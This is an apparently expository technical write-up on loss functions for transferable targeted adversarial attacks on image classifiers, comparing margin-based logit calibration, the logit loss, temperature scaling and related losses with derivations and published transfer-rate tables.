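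The gradient also jumps when the target takes the lead. The gradient magnitude on the target's logit is $0.731/m$ just before the tie and $0.269/m$ at the same distance after it, a drop by a factor of $e$. In both cases the attack raises the target and lowers one rival, with practically no effect on the other classes. This is reasonable while only one class ranks above the target.

A tie can also occur between two non-target classes. With logits of 10 and 9.9 for those two and 5 for the target, the attack raises the target logit with strength 10 and lowers the other two with strengths 7.3 and 2.7. Both have to fall below the target anyway, so lowering both doesn't harm the attack's direction.

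Gradients this large would be a serious problem for a method whose steps are proportional to the gradient, since a single step near a tie could be enormous. The standard attack avoids this because its momentum and sign steps both discard the gradient's overall size. Dividing by a measure of the spread of all the logits would avoid the divergence, because two equal logits do not make that measure zero. A successor to *Logit Margin Matters*, *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024), takes a similar approach using the standard deviation of the logits.

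### Reading the loss

Since $\tilde p_t$ cannot exceed 0.731, the loss cannot drop below 0.313. Before the target leads, $\tilde p_t$ is at most 0.269, so the loss is at least 1.313. A loss below 1.313 therefore means that the target is ahead, but doesn't show by how much.

The loss can rise even when the attack is going well. In the four-class example, it is 0.630 when the target leads by 8. If the target's logit rises to 22 and the others stay the same, the lead grows to 18 but the loss rises to 0.689. The larger divisor brings the rivals' rescaled logits closer together, so the weaker rivals get a larger share of the probability. If the target's logit kept rising, the loss would approach 0.744. With 1,000 classes, the limit is about 5.9.

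Each iteration uses a different $m$, and so in effect a different loss function. The stop-gradient ensures that each step follows the gradient for the current $m$, but losses from different iterations are not on the same scale. A rule that ends the attack when the loss stops falling could therefore end it while the target's lead is still growing. An attacker can track progress by recording the target's unscaled lead, which the method has to compute anyway.

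## What do the rescaled probabilities say about the non-target classes?

Once the target leads, its rescaled probability is at most 0.731, so the non-target classes together hold at least 0.269. Each class's share of that probability determines how hard the attack pushes down its logit. Ordinary cross-entropy mostly pushes down the runner-up. Dividing by a top-two gap larger than 1 spreads the push over more classes, which could help on a model where a different class is the target's main competitor.

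### The runner-up's minimum

Weng and colleagues derive a lower bound for the runner-up's probability from the fact that a maximum is never smaller than an average. With $N$ classes, where $N$ is at least 3, the $N-1$ non-target classes hold more than 0.269 between them. The runner-up has the largest part, so

$$\tilde p_r > \frac{0.269}{N-1}.$$

For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, this is about 0.00027.

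The bound is correct but loose, because it combines two extremes that cannot occur together. The non-target total is close to 0.269 only when the runner-up holds nearly all of it. The runner-up's probability is as low as the non-target average only when all the non-target classes tie, and with 1,000 classes, the non-target total is then 0.997.

A better bound follows from the rescaled lead, which is always 1. The runner-up's probability is therefore a fixed fraction of the target's:

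$$\tilde p_r = e^{-1}\,\tilde p_t \approx 0.368\,\tilde p_t.$$

This holds for any gap and any number of classes. Dividing the numerator and denominator of $\tilde p_r$ by $e^{z_r/m}$ gives

$$\tilde p_r = \frac{1}{e + 1 + \sum_{i \neq t,r} e^{-(z_r - z_i)/m}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{N-1+e},$$

because each of the $N-2$ terms in the sum is at most 1. With 1,000 classes the minimum is about 0.0010, nearly four times the published bound, and the runner-up reaches it when all the non-target classes tie. In the four-class example with logits $(12, 4, 2, 0)$, the minimum is 0.175 and the runner-up's actual probability is 0.196. Without the division, the runner-up's probability is $e^{-m}$ times the target's, which has no positive minimum.

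Equation 13, printed with the published bound, has a sign error. The first exponent in the denominator should be the target's rescaled logit minus the runner-up's, which is 1, but the paper reverses the subtraction and gets −1. With two classes, the printed formula would give the runner-up a probability of 0.731, the same as the target's, and the two would add up to 1.46. The journal version by Weng and colleagues repeats the error. The bound is still valid because the comparison with the average does not use this formula.

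### The other classes have no minimum

Suppose a class $i$ is $d_i$ logits behind the runner-up. The ratio of its rescaled probability to the runner-up's is

$$\frac{\tilde p_i}{\tilde p_r} = e^{-d_i/m},$$

compared with $e^{-d_i}$ under ordinary cross-entropy. A class one gap behind the runner-up gets 37% as much downward push as the runner-up does, and a class ten gaps behind gets 0.005%. Since $d_i/m$ can be arbitrarily large, no class below the runner-up has a guaranteed minimum. With 1,000 classes, the bound ensures that the attack keeps pushing away from one rival, but it guarantees nothing for the other 998.

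A weaker class's push relative to the runner-up's depends on the gap, which is the target's lead over the runner-up. For a class 10 logits behind the runner-up, the ratio of its push to the runner-up's is 0.00005 at a gap of 1, 0.007 at a gap of 2, 0.37 at a gap of 10 and 0.82 at a gap of 50. At gaps below 1, dividing by the gap reduces this ratio for the weaker classes.

The guaranteed minimum applies to the runner-up's probability, and the runner-up's gradient is that probability divided by $m$. With 1,000 classes and a gap of $m = 50$, this gradient is small but at least about 0.00002, whereas ordinary cross-entropy would give less than $10^{-21}$.

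### From one rival to several

In the four-class example, the three non-target classes have logits of 4, 2 and 0. Under ordinary cross-entropy, their shares of the non-target probability are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, whatever the target's logit. Dividing the logits by the top-two gap makes these shares also depend on the target's logit, because that logit determines the gap.

| Target's logit | Top-two gap $m$ | Share of rival with logit 4 | Share of rival with logit 2 | Share of rival with logit 0 |
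|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.0003 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 12 | 8 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 22 | 18 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 104 | 100 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

With a target logit of 12, the direction at the feature layer is

$$W_1 - (0.42\,W_2 + 0.33\,W_3 + 0.25\,W_4),$$

so the attack moves away from all three rivals at once.

In their journal version, Weng and colleagues describe the gap as an adaptive temperature. Zhang and colleagues had earlier explained how temperature affects the direction of an attack. A low temperature concentrates the attack on the target's closest rival, and raising it spreads the attack more evenly until all the rivals count equally. Under margin-based calibration, the gap is small just after the target takes the lead, so nearly all the downward push goes to the closest rival. As the lead grows, the temperature rises automatically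 and the push spreads to the other rivals.

This order makes some sense, because Zhang and colleagues found that giving all classes equal weight slowed their untargeted attacks in the first iterations. But it probably isn't essential, since attacks with a fixed temperature of 5 or 10 transfer about as well in most of Weng and colleagues' tests.

With 1,000 classes, the push can spread too thinly to have much effect on any one rival. Suppose that the target leads the runner-up by 10 logits, nine classes are 2 logits behind the runner-up, and the other 989 are 10 logits behind it. Ordinary cross-entropy directs 44% of the downward push at the runner-up, 54% at the nine and 2% at the rest. After the logits are divided by the gap, the shares are 0.3%, 2% and 98%, so nearly all the push goes to classes that are individually unlikely to compete with the target.

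Much of that push may also cancel out. Weng and colleagues note that the weight vectors of all ImageNet classes sum to almost zero, so moving away from every class equally has almost no net effect. The benefit of pushing against several strong competing classes should therefore be greatest at moderate gaps. At very large gaps, the attack does little more than raise the target's logit.

### When another model has a different runner-up

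An attack can measure the target's competitors only on the surrogate. If the unseen model's strongest competitor is the class that ranks third on the surrogate, an attack that has mostly lowered the surrogate's runner-up may fail. In the four-class example with a target logit of 12, ordinary cross-entropy directs 12% of the downward push at the third-ranked class. Dividing the logits by the top-two gap raises that share to 33%.

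Different models sometimes assign the same adversarial image to different wrong classes. In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) built images that fooled one network and checked whether a second network made the same mistake, made a different one or classified them correctly. Most images that fooled the second network caused the same mistake. But in one-step targeted attacks on STL-10, a set of photographs with ten classes, about 20% of the images caused a different mistake. This happened even when both networks had the same architecture and initial weights. Larger perturbations caused the networks to make the same mistake more often, but didn't reduce the number of different mistakes.

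Waseda and colleagues suggest that the networks disagree because an altered photograph of a cat can contain faint features of both "dog" and "frog", and each network relies on these features to a different extent. Their results show that the second network can predict a third class, but they don't show where that class ranked on the first network. The experiments also used only ten classes, and a one-step attack stops much earlier than the standard test's 300-iteration attacks.

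Zhang and colleagues tested attacks with 1,000 classes and recorded the target's rank on the unseen model as well as whether it came first. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and DenseNet-121 as the unseen model, ordinary cross-entropy succeeded 38.2% of the time and the target's average rank was 22.2, so its average rank in the failed attacks was about 35. A few very bad failures could account for much of this average, but it suggests that lowering one extra rival would often not have been enough.

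A loss that gives every class equal weight raised the success rate to 70.2% and improved the average rank to 4.5, or about 13 among the failures. This fits the idea that spreading the push across more classes helps on other models. But the gradient of this loss also stays the same size throughout the attack, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the broader push.

A more direct approach is to suppress particular rival classes. In *Enhancing Targeted Transferability via Suppressing High-Confidence Labels*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues first checked whether classes that rank high on the surrogate also get high confidence on other models. They split the classes by their rank on ResNet-50 into those ranked 2 to 500, excluding the original class, and those ranked 501 to 1,000. The higher-ranked group had higher average confidence on all three unseen models, for both original and attacked images.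 The split is very coarse, but the result suggests that the surrogate's ranking contains useful information about rivals on other models.

The original class is a special case because it can return on another model after almost disappearing on the surrogate. In one example from the same paper, an attack tried to get a photograph of a bulbul, a songbird, labeled "church". ResNet-50's confidence in "bulbul" fell from 0.96 to 0.0, but Inception-v3 still gave that label 0.87. Once a class has fallen this far on the surrogate, ordinary cross-entropy barely pushes it down further. Margin-based calibration would push it down harder if the top-two gap were large enough, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum push.

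For the first 150 of 200 iterations, the attack that Zeng and colleagues propose combines the logit loss with a weaker term that suppresses the original class. The attacker then picks ten other high-confidence classes and suppresses those as well for the last 50.

These non-target classes often resemble the target. If the target is "bulbul", they may include other birds such as "jay" and "jacamar", so pushing the image away from them can also lower the target's score. To limit this, Zeng and colleagues keep only the part of the new gradient that is perpendicular to the main one.

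The full method beat the logit loss in most of their tests, usually by a small amount:

| Surrogate model | Unseen model | Logit loss | With suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | 70.0% | 74.9% |
| ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | 61.9% | 63.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | 42.6% | 48.1% |
| VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 | 13.6% | 13.6% |

The comparison adds suppression of the original class and of ten extra classes at the same time, so the gains do not show how much the ten extra classes contribute. Suppressing the original class may account for a good part of the gains, because its logit may rise under the plain logit loss, which *On Single-Model Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2023) identifies as a cause of poor transfer.

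Margin-based calibration may also help because the target resembles its closest rivals. Ordinary cross-entropy concentrates its downward push on the surrogate's runner-up, which may look like the target. When the gap is above 1, dividing the logits by the gap reduces the runner-up's share of that push, and so may preserve more of the features the two classes share. None of these experiments tests this explanation or separates the change in the rivals' shares from the other effects of dividing by the gap.

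### Two meanings of calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Of the images it labels with 80% confidence, about 80% should have that label. One common way to improve calibration is to divide the logits by a fixed temperature, chosen on labelled images so that confidence and accuracy agree.

Weng and colleagues use "calibrating" differently, to mean rescaling the logits so that the attack keeps making progress. They took the idea of a temperature from knowledge distillation, in which a small network learns from the softened probabilities of a larger one. They do not compare the rescaled probabilities with accuracy, and the method does not need them to match.

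Dividing by the gap keeps the ranking of the classes for each image, but it can change which of two images has the more confident prediction. The ordinary softmax gives the top class a probability of 0.49 for logits of $(4.1, 4, 2, 0)$ and 0.9996 for $(12, 4, 2, 0)$. After the division, these probabilities become 0.73 and 0.53, so the image with the narrower lead now has the higher one. In the example with 1,000 classes, the target leads by 10 logits, but its rescaled probability is only 0.007.

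The division also removes information that helps judge whether a label is right. *Deep Metric Transfer for Label Propagation with Limited Annotated Data* (2018) describes training a classifier on labels guessed by another algorithm, using the top-two gap to measure confidence in each guess. When the researchers sorted validation images by this gap, it was a good indicator of the guessed labels' accuracy. After margin-based calibration, the gap is 1 for every image, so it could not be used to sort them.

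## What other losses keep the gradient from vanishing?

Dividing the logits by the top-two gap is one of several ways to keep the gradient from vanishing once the target class has the highest logit. Some researchers replaced cross-entropy with a loss that has no softmax, and others kept cross-entropy but rescaled the logits differently. These losses differ in how quickly their gradients shrink and in which non-target logits they lower.

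### A distance in curved space

In 2020, Li and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with a distance in the Poincaré ball, a model of hyperbolic geometry in which distances grow without limit towards the surface of a unit ball. They put the target near the surface and expected the gradient to grow as the attack approached the target.

To place the logits inside the ball, they divide them by the sum of their absolute values, $u = z/\lVert z\rVert_1$. The target is the point with 1 for the target class and 0 for every other class. This point lies on the surface, infinitely far from everything inside, so they subtract $\xi = 0.0001$ from its one non-zero entry to get a nearby point $v$. The loss is the distance between $u$ and $v$:

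$$L_{Po} = \operatorname{arccosh}\left(1 + \frac{2\lVert u-v\rVert_2^2}{(1-\lVert u\rVert_2^2)(1-\lVert v\rVert_2^2)}\right).$$

Let $S$ be the sum of the absolute logits and $R$ the sum of their squares. For a positive target logit that is not almost alone in $S$, the gradient is approximately

$$\frac{\partial L_{Po}}{\partial z_t} \approx -\frac{2(S-z_t)}{S^2-R}.$$

With the logits $(12, 4, 2, 0)$ and the first class as the target, the full gradient is about $(-0.075, 0.182, 0.086, 0)$. Raising the target's logit to 22 changes the gradient to about $(-0.043, 0.186, 0.100, 0)$. The same change shrinks the cross-entropy gradient by a factor of 22,000, so this loss does avoid saturation, but its gradient hardly grows.

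On real networks, the gradient has little room to grow. Zhang and colleagues found that the logits for an image almost always sum to nearly zero, for both original and adversarial images. The absolute values of the non-target logits then add up to at least $z_t$, so the target's entry in $u$ cannot exceed about one half. This keeps $u$ well away from the surface, where the distance becomes steep.

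Li and colleagues also wanted to move the image away from its original class, $y$. They added a triplet term, a device from metric learning that compares the distance to a desired label with the distance to an undesired one. Written out for the logits, it is

$$L_{Trip} = \left[\frac{|z_y| - |z_t|}{\lVert z\rVert_2} + \gamma\right]_+,$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. The total loss is $L_{Po} + \lambda L_{Trip}$. With many classes, the triplet term raises the target's logit and lowers the original's with a strength of roughly $\lambda/\lVert z\rVert_2$ each, until the target is far enough ahead for the bracket to turn negative. The absolute values have an odd side effect. If the original class's logit drops below zero, the term pushes it back up towards zero.

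Doubling every logit doubles the target's lead but changes neither term. This may be why the margin levelled off under this loss in Weng and colleagues' plots, only slightly later than under cross-entropy.

Zhao and colleagues objected for a different reason. They argued that the loss makes the gradient grow during the attack, so the steps become too large and overshoot the minimum. In their test with several surrogates, this loss beat cross-entropy after 20 iterations but lost to it after 100. Zhang and colleagues also found it weak with more than one surrogate. When they built images on ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 together and tested them on VGG-16, the loss succeeded 48.7% of the time, compared with 54.9% for cross-entropy.

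The weakness is real, but overshooting probably doesn't explain it, because the sign method moves each colour value by the same step $\alpha$ whatever the size of the gradient. A growing gradient could still affect the momentum. Li and colleagues' algorithm leaves out the usual division by the gradient's L1 norm, so a large recent gradient outweighs older, smaller ones. In Zhao and colleagues' unlimited attacks from random noise, which ran without momentum, DenseNet-121 classified 88.1% of the images built on ResNet-50 with this loss as the target class, compared with 84.1% for the logit loss and 69.3% for cross-entropy.

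### Raising one logit and ignoring the rest

Zhao and colleagues' own remedy was to drop the softmax:

$$L_{Logit} = -z_t, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{Logit}}{\partial z_t} = -1, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{Logit}}{\partial z_i} = 0 \quad (i \neq t).$$

When the loss is the negative target logit, its gradient at the features is $-W_t$, so the attack moves them along the target's weight vector at every iteration. This gradient doesn't shrink as the target logit grows, and the loss has no hyperparameters to tune.

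Zhao and colleagues tested the logit loss on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service, with 100 adversarial images computed against four surrogate models at once. The target appeared among the returned labels for 18 images with the logit loss, 8 with the Poincaré and triplet loss, and 7 with cross-entropy. The logit loss also helped with universal perturbations, which are single changes added to many images. The researchers computed one for each target class, starting from a plain grey image. On VGG-16, the network they used to compute the perturbations, the success rate was 65.9% with the logit loss and 20.1% with cross-entropy.

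The zero in the formula is a weakness because the logit loss counts a change to the image as progress even if it raises the target's strongest rival as well. This matters most when one class is the main obstacle. If the network already ranked the target second, the attack mainly has to get past the original class, and cross-entropy beat the logit loss by 89.9% to 83.8%. For targets ranked last, the logit loss won by 52.8% to 25.1%.

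The balanced logit loss in *On Single-Model Transferable Targeted Attacks* partly addresses this by including the original class's logit as well as the target's. The simplest loss of this kind is $z_y - z_t$, which has a gradient of $-1$ on the target's logit, $+1$ on the original's and 0 on all the others. It penalizes the original class's logit for rising along with the target's, but doesn't penalize a rise in any other class's logit.

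### Pushing down every class equally

Relative cross-entropy, the loss with which Zhang and colleagues gave every class equal weight, includes all the rivals. They start from the cross-entropy for one class and subtract the average cross-entropy over all $N$ classes. For a targeted attack, this is

$$L_{Rel} = -\log p_t + \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \log p_k.$$

Each $\log p_k$ equals $z_k$ minus the same term, $\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$. That term cancels, along with everything that could saturate, and leaves

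$$L_{Rel} = \bar z - z_t, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{Rel}}{\partial z_t} = -\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right), \qquad \frac{\partial L_{Rel}}{\partial z_i} = \frac{1}{N} \quad (i \neq t),$$

where $\bar z$ is the average logit. Despite its name, this is the logit loss plus the average logit.

With 1,000 classes, each rival gets a push of only 0.001, and even that has almost no effect on the image because the logits sum to nearly zero. If they summed to exactly zero for every image, $\bar z$ would always be zero and the two losses would be identical. The near-zero sum results from training. For every training image, the cross-entropy gradients on the logits sum to zero, so plain gradient descent never changes the sum of the classes' weight vectors. Weight decay, a standard part of training that steadily shrinks the weights, then reduces whatever sum was there at the start.

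The results agree with this. Zhang and colleagues describe their targeted transfer as comparable to the logit loss. For attacks transferred from ResNet-50, they report success rates of 70.2% on DenseNet-121 and 59.8% on VGG-16, while Zhao and colleagues report 72.5% and 62.7% with the logit loss. The settings differ slightly, since Zhang and colleagues used 200 iterations and a step size of 4.

The other parts of the standard attack are still necessary with relative cross-entropy. Without momentum, resizing and smoothing, it reached only 3.9% on DenseNet-121, compared with 0.5% for plain cross-entropy.

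The loss also starts slowly because its equal push has the same direction wherever the image starts, whereas cross-entropy gives more weight to the closest class boundary.

### What a high temperature does

Dividing all the logits by a fixed temperature $T$ keeps the softmax, and with it a stronger push against stronger rivals. Write $p_i^{(T)}$ for the softmax probabilities of the divided logits. The gradient is

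$$\frac{\partial L_T}{\partial z_t} = -\frac{1-p_t^{(T)}}{T}, \qquad \frac{\partial L_T}{\partial z_i} = \frac{p_i^{(T)}}{T} \quad (i \neq t).$$

A fixed temperature only postpones saturation.

When $T$ is much larger than the differences between the logits, every $e^{(z_i-\bar z)/T}$ is close to 1. To first order,

$$p_i^{(T)} \approx \frac{1}{N}\left(1 + \frac{z_i - \bar z}{T}\right),$$

which tends to $1/N$ as $T$ grows. The gradient therefore approaches

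$$\frac{1}{T}\left(\frac{1}{N} - 1\right) \text{ for the target}, \qquad \frac{1}{T}\cdot\frac{1}{N} \text{ for every other class}.$$

At high temperature $T$, the cross-entropy gradient approaches the gradient of relative cross-entropy multiplied by $1/T$. Its direction is also very close to that of the logit loss gradient, with a cosine similarity of $\sqrt{1-1/N}$, or 0.9995 for 1,000 classes. Weng and colleagues reach the same conclusion at the feature layer, where the limit is $-W_t/T$ plus a term proportional to the sum of all the weight vectors, which is nearly zero. They treat the logit loss as a special case of high-temperature cross-entropy because the sign method ignores the factor $1/T$.

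The next table shows the approach to the limit for the logits $(12, 4, 2, 0)$, with the first class as the target. It gives the gradient multiplied by $T$, so that only the softmax part varies.

| Temperature | Target | Rival with logit 4 | Rival with logit 2 | Rival with logit 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.0004 | 0.0003 | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |
| 5 | −0.300 | 0.141 | 0.095 | 0.064 |
| 20 | −0.646 | 0.237 | 0.215 | 0.194 |
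| 100 | −0.731 | 0.248 | 0.244 | 0.239 |
| Limit | −0.750 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

At very low temperatures the push goes entirely to the runner-up class, which Zhang and colleagues identify as the direction of the Carlini-Wagner loss, a difference between two logits. They tested a range of temperatures with untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 and measured how far the true class fell in the ranking of 1,000 classes. Its average rank was 753 at a temperature of 1, 947 at 2, 988 at 4 and 999.6 at 8. With relative cross-entropy it was 1,000, so a temperature of 8 was almost at the limit on this measure.

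### The best temperature depends on the surrogate

Weng and colleagues ran targeted attacks with eight temperatures. The table gives transfer rates after 300 iterations for one unseen model per surrogate.

| Loss | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | VGG-16 to DenseNet-121 | Inception-v3 to DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $T = 0.5$ | 19.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| $T = 1$ | 42.7% | 18.4% | 0.3% | 1.9% |
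| $T = 2$ | 67.7% | 36.1% | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| $T = 5$ | 77.8% | 47.5% | 7.8% | 3.3% |
| $T = 10$ | 77.0% | 49.3% | 11.7% | 2.7% |
| $T = 20$ | 74.3% | 46.2% | 13.8% | 3.1% |
| $T = 50$ | 72.7% | 44.8% | 14.5% | 3.0% |
| $T = 100$ | 72.3% | 44.7% | 13.9% | 3.0% |
| Logit loss | 71.8% | 43.5% | 13.9% | 3.0% |

For attacks from ResNet-50, the success rate rises steeply up to a temperature of 5, then falls back to the logit loss's rate, as the limit predicts. The peak is about 6 percentage points above the logit loss. Neither loss has a vanishing gradient at that end of the range, so the gain probably comes from lowering the highest non-target logits more strongly. For attacks from VGG-16, there is hardly any peak. They need a temperature of about 20 or more, and the results barely change beyond that.

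Weng and colleagues describe 5 as the best overall temperature for DenseNet-121, but in their results, 10 does better on two unseen models and equally well on the third. For Inception-v3, all the rates are so low that the differences mean little.

They suggest that shallower networks need higher temperatures. ResNet-18 did best at 10 and the deeper ResNet-50 at 5, while VGG-16 did best at about 50 and the slightly deeper VGG-19 at about 20. But these are only two pairs of networks, and the best temperature can also depend on the unseen model. Images built on VGG-19 transferred best to DenseNet-121 at 20 but to VGG-16 at 10. Differences in logit scale could also explain the pattern. If one network's logits were always twice as large as another's, it would need twice the temperature to get the same probabilities.

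The best temperature also depends on the number of iterations. For attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, a temperature of 2 gave a success rate of 34.2% after 20 iterations, compared with 33.3% at 5 and 30.0% at 100. After 300 iterations, a temperature of 2 was 10 percentage points behind a temperature of 5.

The number of test images made almost no difference. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, a temperature of 5 gave 92.0% on DenseNet-121 for 1,000 images and 92.6% for both 5,000 and 10,000. The target was always the class that the network ranked second. Zhao and colleagues' results show that such targets are the easiest, although Weng and colleagues call this the worst case. High temperatures lost much of their advantage on these targets. For the 1,000 images, a temperature of 20 reached 83.0%, barely above the 81.2% of ordinary cross-entropy. This again suggests that a concentrated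 push helps when one class is the main obstacle.

An attacker cannot tune $T$ on the unseen model, and a value tuned for one surrogate may not suit another. This is a reason to use a factor that adapts to the logits, such as the top-two gap, but Weng and colleagues' main sweep weakens the argument. Across its twelve pairs of networks, a temperature of 20 was never more than 3.5 percentage points below the best temperature for that pair. That temperature is a safe choice for someone who does not want to tune, though an adaptive factor could still recover some of those points.

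### Using the angle

Weng and colleagues also tried a loss that removes the scale of both the features and the weights. It is minus the cosine of the angle $\theta$ between the features and the target's weight vector:

$$L_{Angle} = -\cos\theta = -\frac{W_t^{\top}\phi}{\lVert W_t\rVert\,\lVert\phi\rVert}.$$

Without the constant $b_t$, the numerator is the target's logit. If the length of the feature vector $\phi$ stays fixed, the gradient on that logit is $-1/(\lVert W_t\rVert\,\lVert\phi\rVert)$, and the gradient on the other logits is zero.

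In a real attack, the length of the features can change along with the logit. Taking this into account, the full gradient at the features is

$$\frac{\partial L_{Angle}}{\partial \phi} = -\frac{1}{\lVert\phi\rVert}\left(\frac{W_t}{\lVert W_t\rVert} - \cos\theta\,\frac{\phi}{\lVert\phi\rVert}\right).$$

The bracket is perpendicular to $\phi$ and has length $\sin\theta$. The loss therefore turns the features towards the target's weight vector but has no gradient along their length, although longer features would also widen the target's lead. The gradient would vanish if the two vectors pointed in the same direction.

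Turning the features with an angle-based loss works quickly on some surrogates. In transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, this loss reached a 38.9% success rate after 20 iterations, compared with 31.4% for the logit loss. Its final rate was 77.2%, and adding a temperature of 5 raised that to 82.4%.

The angle-based loss failed on VGG-16. Only 0.5% of the images built on that network reached their target on DenseNet-121, and adding the loss to an attack with a temperature of 5 cut the rate from 7.8% to 2.3%. Weng and colleagues don't explain the failure. VGG-16 is also the surrogate that needs the highest temperature, so its images may transfer only when the target logit's lead becomes very large. The angle-based loss would be poorly suited to producing such a lead because it never lengthens the features, but no experiment has tested this explanation.

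### Combining the gap with the standard deviation

If an attacker divides the logits by a positive quantity $s$ and treats $s$ as a constant during differentiation, the gradient is $-(1-\tilde p_t)/s$ on the target's logit and $\tilde p_i/s$ on each of the others. For example, $s$ can be a fixed temperature or the top-two gap.

The top-two gap depends on only two logits. *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* criticises earlier calibrations for neglecting the standard deviation of the logits, $\sigma$, which reflects all the classes, and uses $\sigma$ together with the margin.

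On its own, though, $\sigma$ would not rule out saturation. For the logits $(12, 4, 2, 0)$, it is about 4.6, so dividing by it would reduce the target's lead from 8 to 1.8. But suppose the target leads 999 rivals with equal logits by $m$. The standard deviation is then $m\sqrt{N-1}/N$, and the lead after division is

$$\frac{N}{\sqrt{N-1}} \approx 31.6,$$

whatever the value of $m$. At that lead, $1-\tilde p_t$ is only about two parts in a hundred billion. This is an extreme case, because real rivals are spread out and make $\sigma$ larger, but it shows why the margin is still useful. The combined method also brings back a constant that the user has to choose, which the paper sets to 2.

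*On Single-Model Transferable Targeted Attacks* proposes a more general approach, a transformation of the logits that can be applied before different losses. It is meant to counter both the vanishing gradient of cross-entropy and the growing gradient of the Poincaré and triplet loss. It improved transfer with both losses, which suggests that rescaling the logits can be combined with changing the loss.

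### The losses side by side

The table lists the gradients with respect to the logits and the constants a user has to set, excluding the step size and other attack settings. For the Poincaré and triplet loss, the formula covers only the distance term.

| Loss | Gradient on the target's logit | Gradient on the other logits | Settings to tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | $-(1-p_t)$ | $p_i$ | None |
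| Poincaré and triplet | About $-2(S-z_t)/(S^2-R)$ | Moves positive rivals towards zero, with an extra push on the original class | $\xi$, $\lambda$, $\gamma$ |
| Logit loss | $-1$ | 0 | None |
| Original minus target, $z_y - z_t$ | $-1$ | 1 for the original class, 0 for the rest | None |
| Relative cross-entropy | $-(1-1/N)$ | $1/N$ | None |
| Cross-entropy with fixed temperature | $-(1-p_t^{(T)})/T$ | $p_i^{(T)}/T$ | $T$ |
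| Angle-based | $-1/(\lVert W_t\rVert\,\lVert\phi\rVert)$ at fixed feature length | 0 at fixed feature length | None |
| Margin-based calibration | $-(1-\tilde p_t)/m$ | $\tilde p_i/m$ | None |
| Calibration by margin and standard deviation | $-(1-\tilde p_t)/s$ | $\tilde p_i/s$ | One constant, set to 2 |

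## How much does the rescaling improve transfer to other models?

Margin-based calibration transfers much better than ordinary cross-entropy but only slightly better than the logit loss. In the main comparison by Weng and colleagues, transfer rates after 300 iterations average 9.5% for cross-entropy, 22.4% for the logit loss and 24.0% for margin-based calibration across all twelve pairs of networks. Two other research groups later found that the logit loss and margin-based calibration transfer about equally well. Attacks that vary the input image or mix the network's internal features have since raised transfer by far more than the difference between these two losses.

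### The main comparison

The table gives transfer rates after 20, 100 and 300 iterations. Each figure for a single pair is the average of five runs.

| Loss | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | VGG-16 to DenseNet-121 | Inception-v3 to DenseNet-121 | Average of all twelve pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 27.0 / 40.2 / 42.7% | 12.3 / 17.2 / 18.4% | 0.6 / 0.3 / 0.3% | 0.6 / 1.3 / 1.9% | 6.0 / 8.8 / 9.5% |
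| Poincaré and triplet | 27.9 / 51.2 / 54.8% | 11.0 / 14.8 / 15.0% | 0.7 / 0.6 / 0.5% | 0.6 / 1.7 / 2.5% | 6.1 / 10.5 / 10.9% |
| Logit loss | 31.4 / 64.0 / 71.8% | 17.4 / 38.6 / 43.5% | 3.5 / 12.0 / 13.9% | 0.6 / 1.9 / 3.0% | 8.4 / 19.5 / 22.4% |
| Temperature of 5 | 33.3 / 69.9 / 77.8% | 19.3 / 43.4 / 47.5% | 3.3 / 7.6 / 7.8% | 0.5 / 1.9 / 3.3% | 8.8 / 20.6 / 22.9% |
| Margin-based calibration | 33.3 / 65.8 / 76.5% | 18.8 / 42.8 / 47.2% | 3.5 / 12.5 / 14.5% | 0.7 / 2.1 / 3.1% | 8.7 / 20.8 / 24.0% |

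Margin-based calibration is 14.4 points ahead of cross-entropy on average, and the logit loss alone accounts for 12.8 of those points.

Most of the difference appears only in longer runs. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, margin-based calibration leads cross-entropy by 6 points after 20 iterations, 26 after 100 and 34 after 300. In the last 200 iterations, cross-entropy gains 2.5 points and margin-based calibration gains 10.7. On this pair, margin-based calibration improves more slowly than a temperature of 5, trailing it by 4 points after 100 iterations and by about 1 after 300.

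The choice of surrogate matters more than the choice among the last three losses in the table. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, no loss exceeds a 3.3% success rate on any unseen network. VGG-16 needs a temperature well above 5, and margin-based calibration does best there because its divisor keeps growing with the target's lead, but its success rate is still only 14.5%. Weng and colleagues recommend margin-based calibration as the best single choice across all four surrogates. But an attacker can choose the surrogate, and has little reason to choose VGG-16 when ResNet-50 transfers five times as well to the same unseen network. With ResNet-50, a temperature of 5 works just as well as margin-based calibration.

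The paper does not report how much the five runs varied, but its rates for the logit loss can be roughly checked against those of Zhao and colleagues, who had already measured the same twelve pairs with the same settings. The two sets of rates differ by 0.8 points on average and by 2.3 at most. Margin-based calibration beats the logit loss by 3.3 to 4.7 points in four cases (from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 and VGG-16, and from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 and VGG-16), so those gains are probably real. With VGG-16 or Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the gain ranges from −0.3 to 0.6 points, which could easily be noise.

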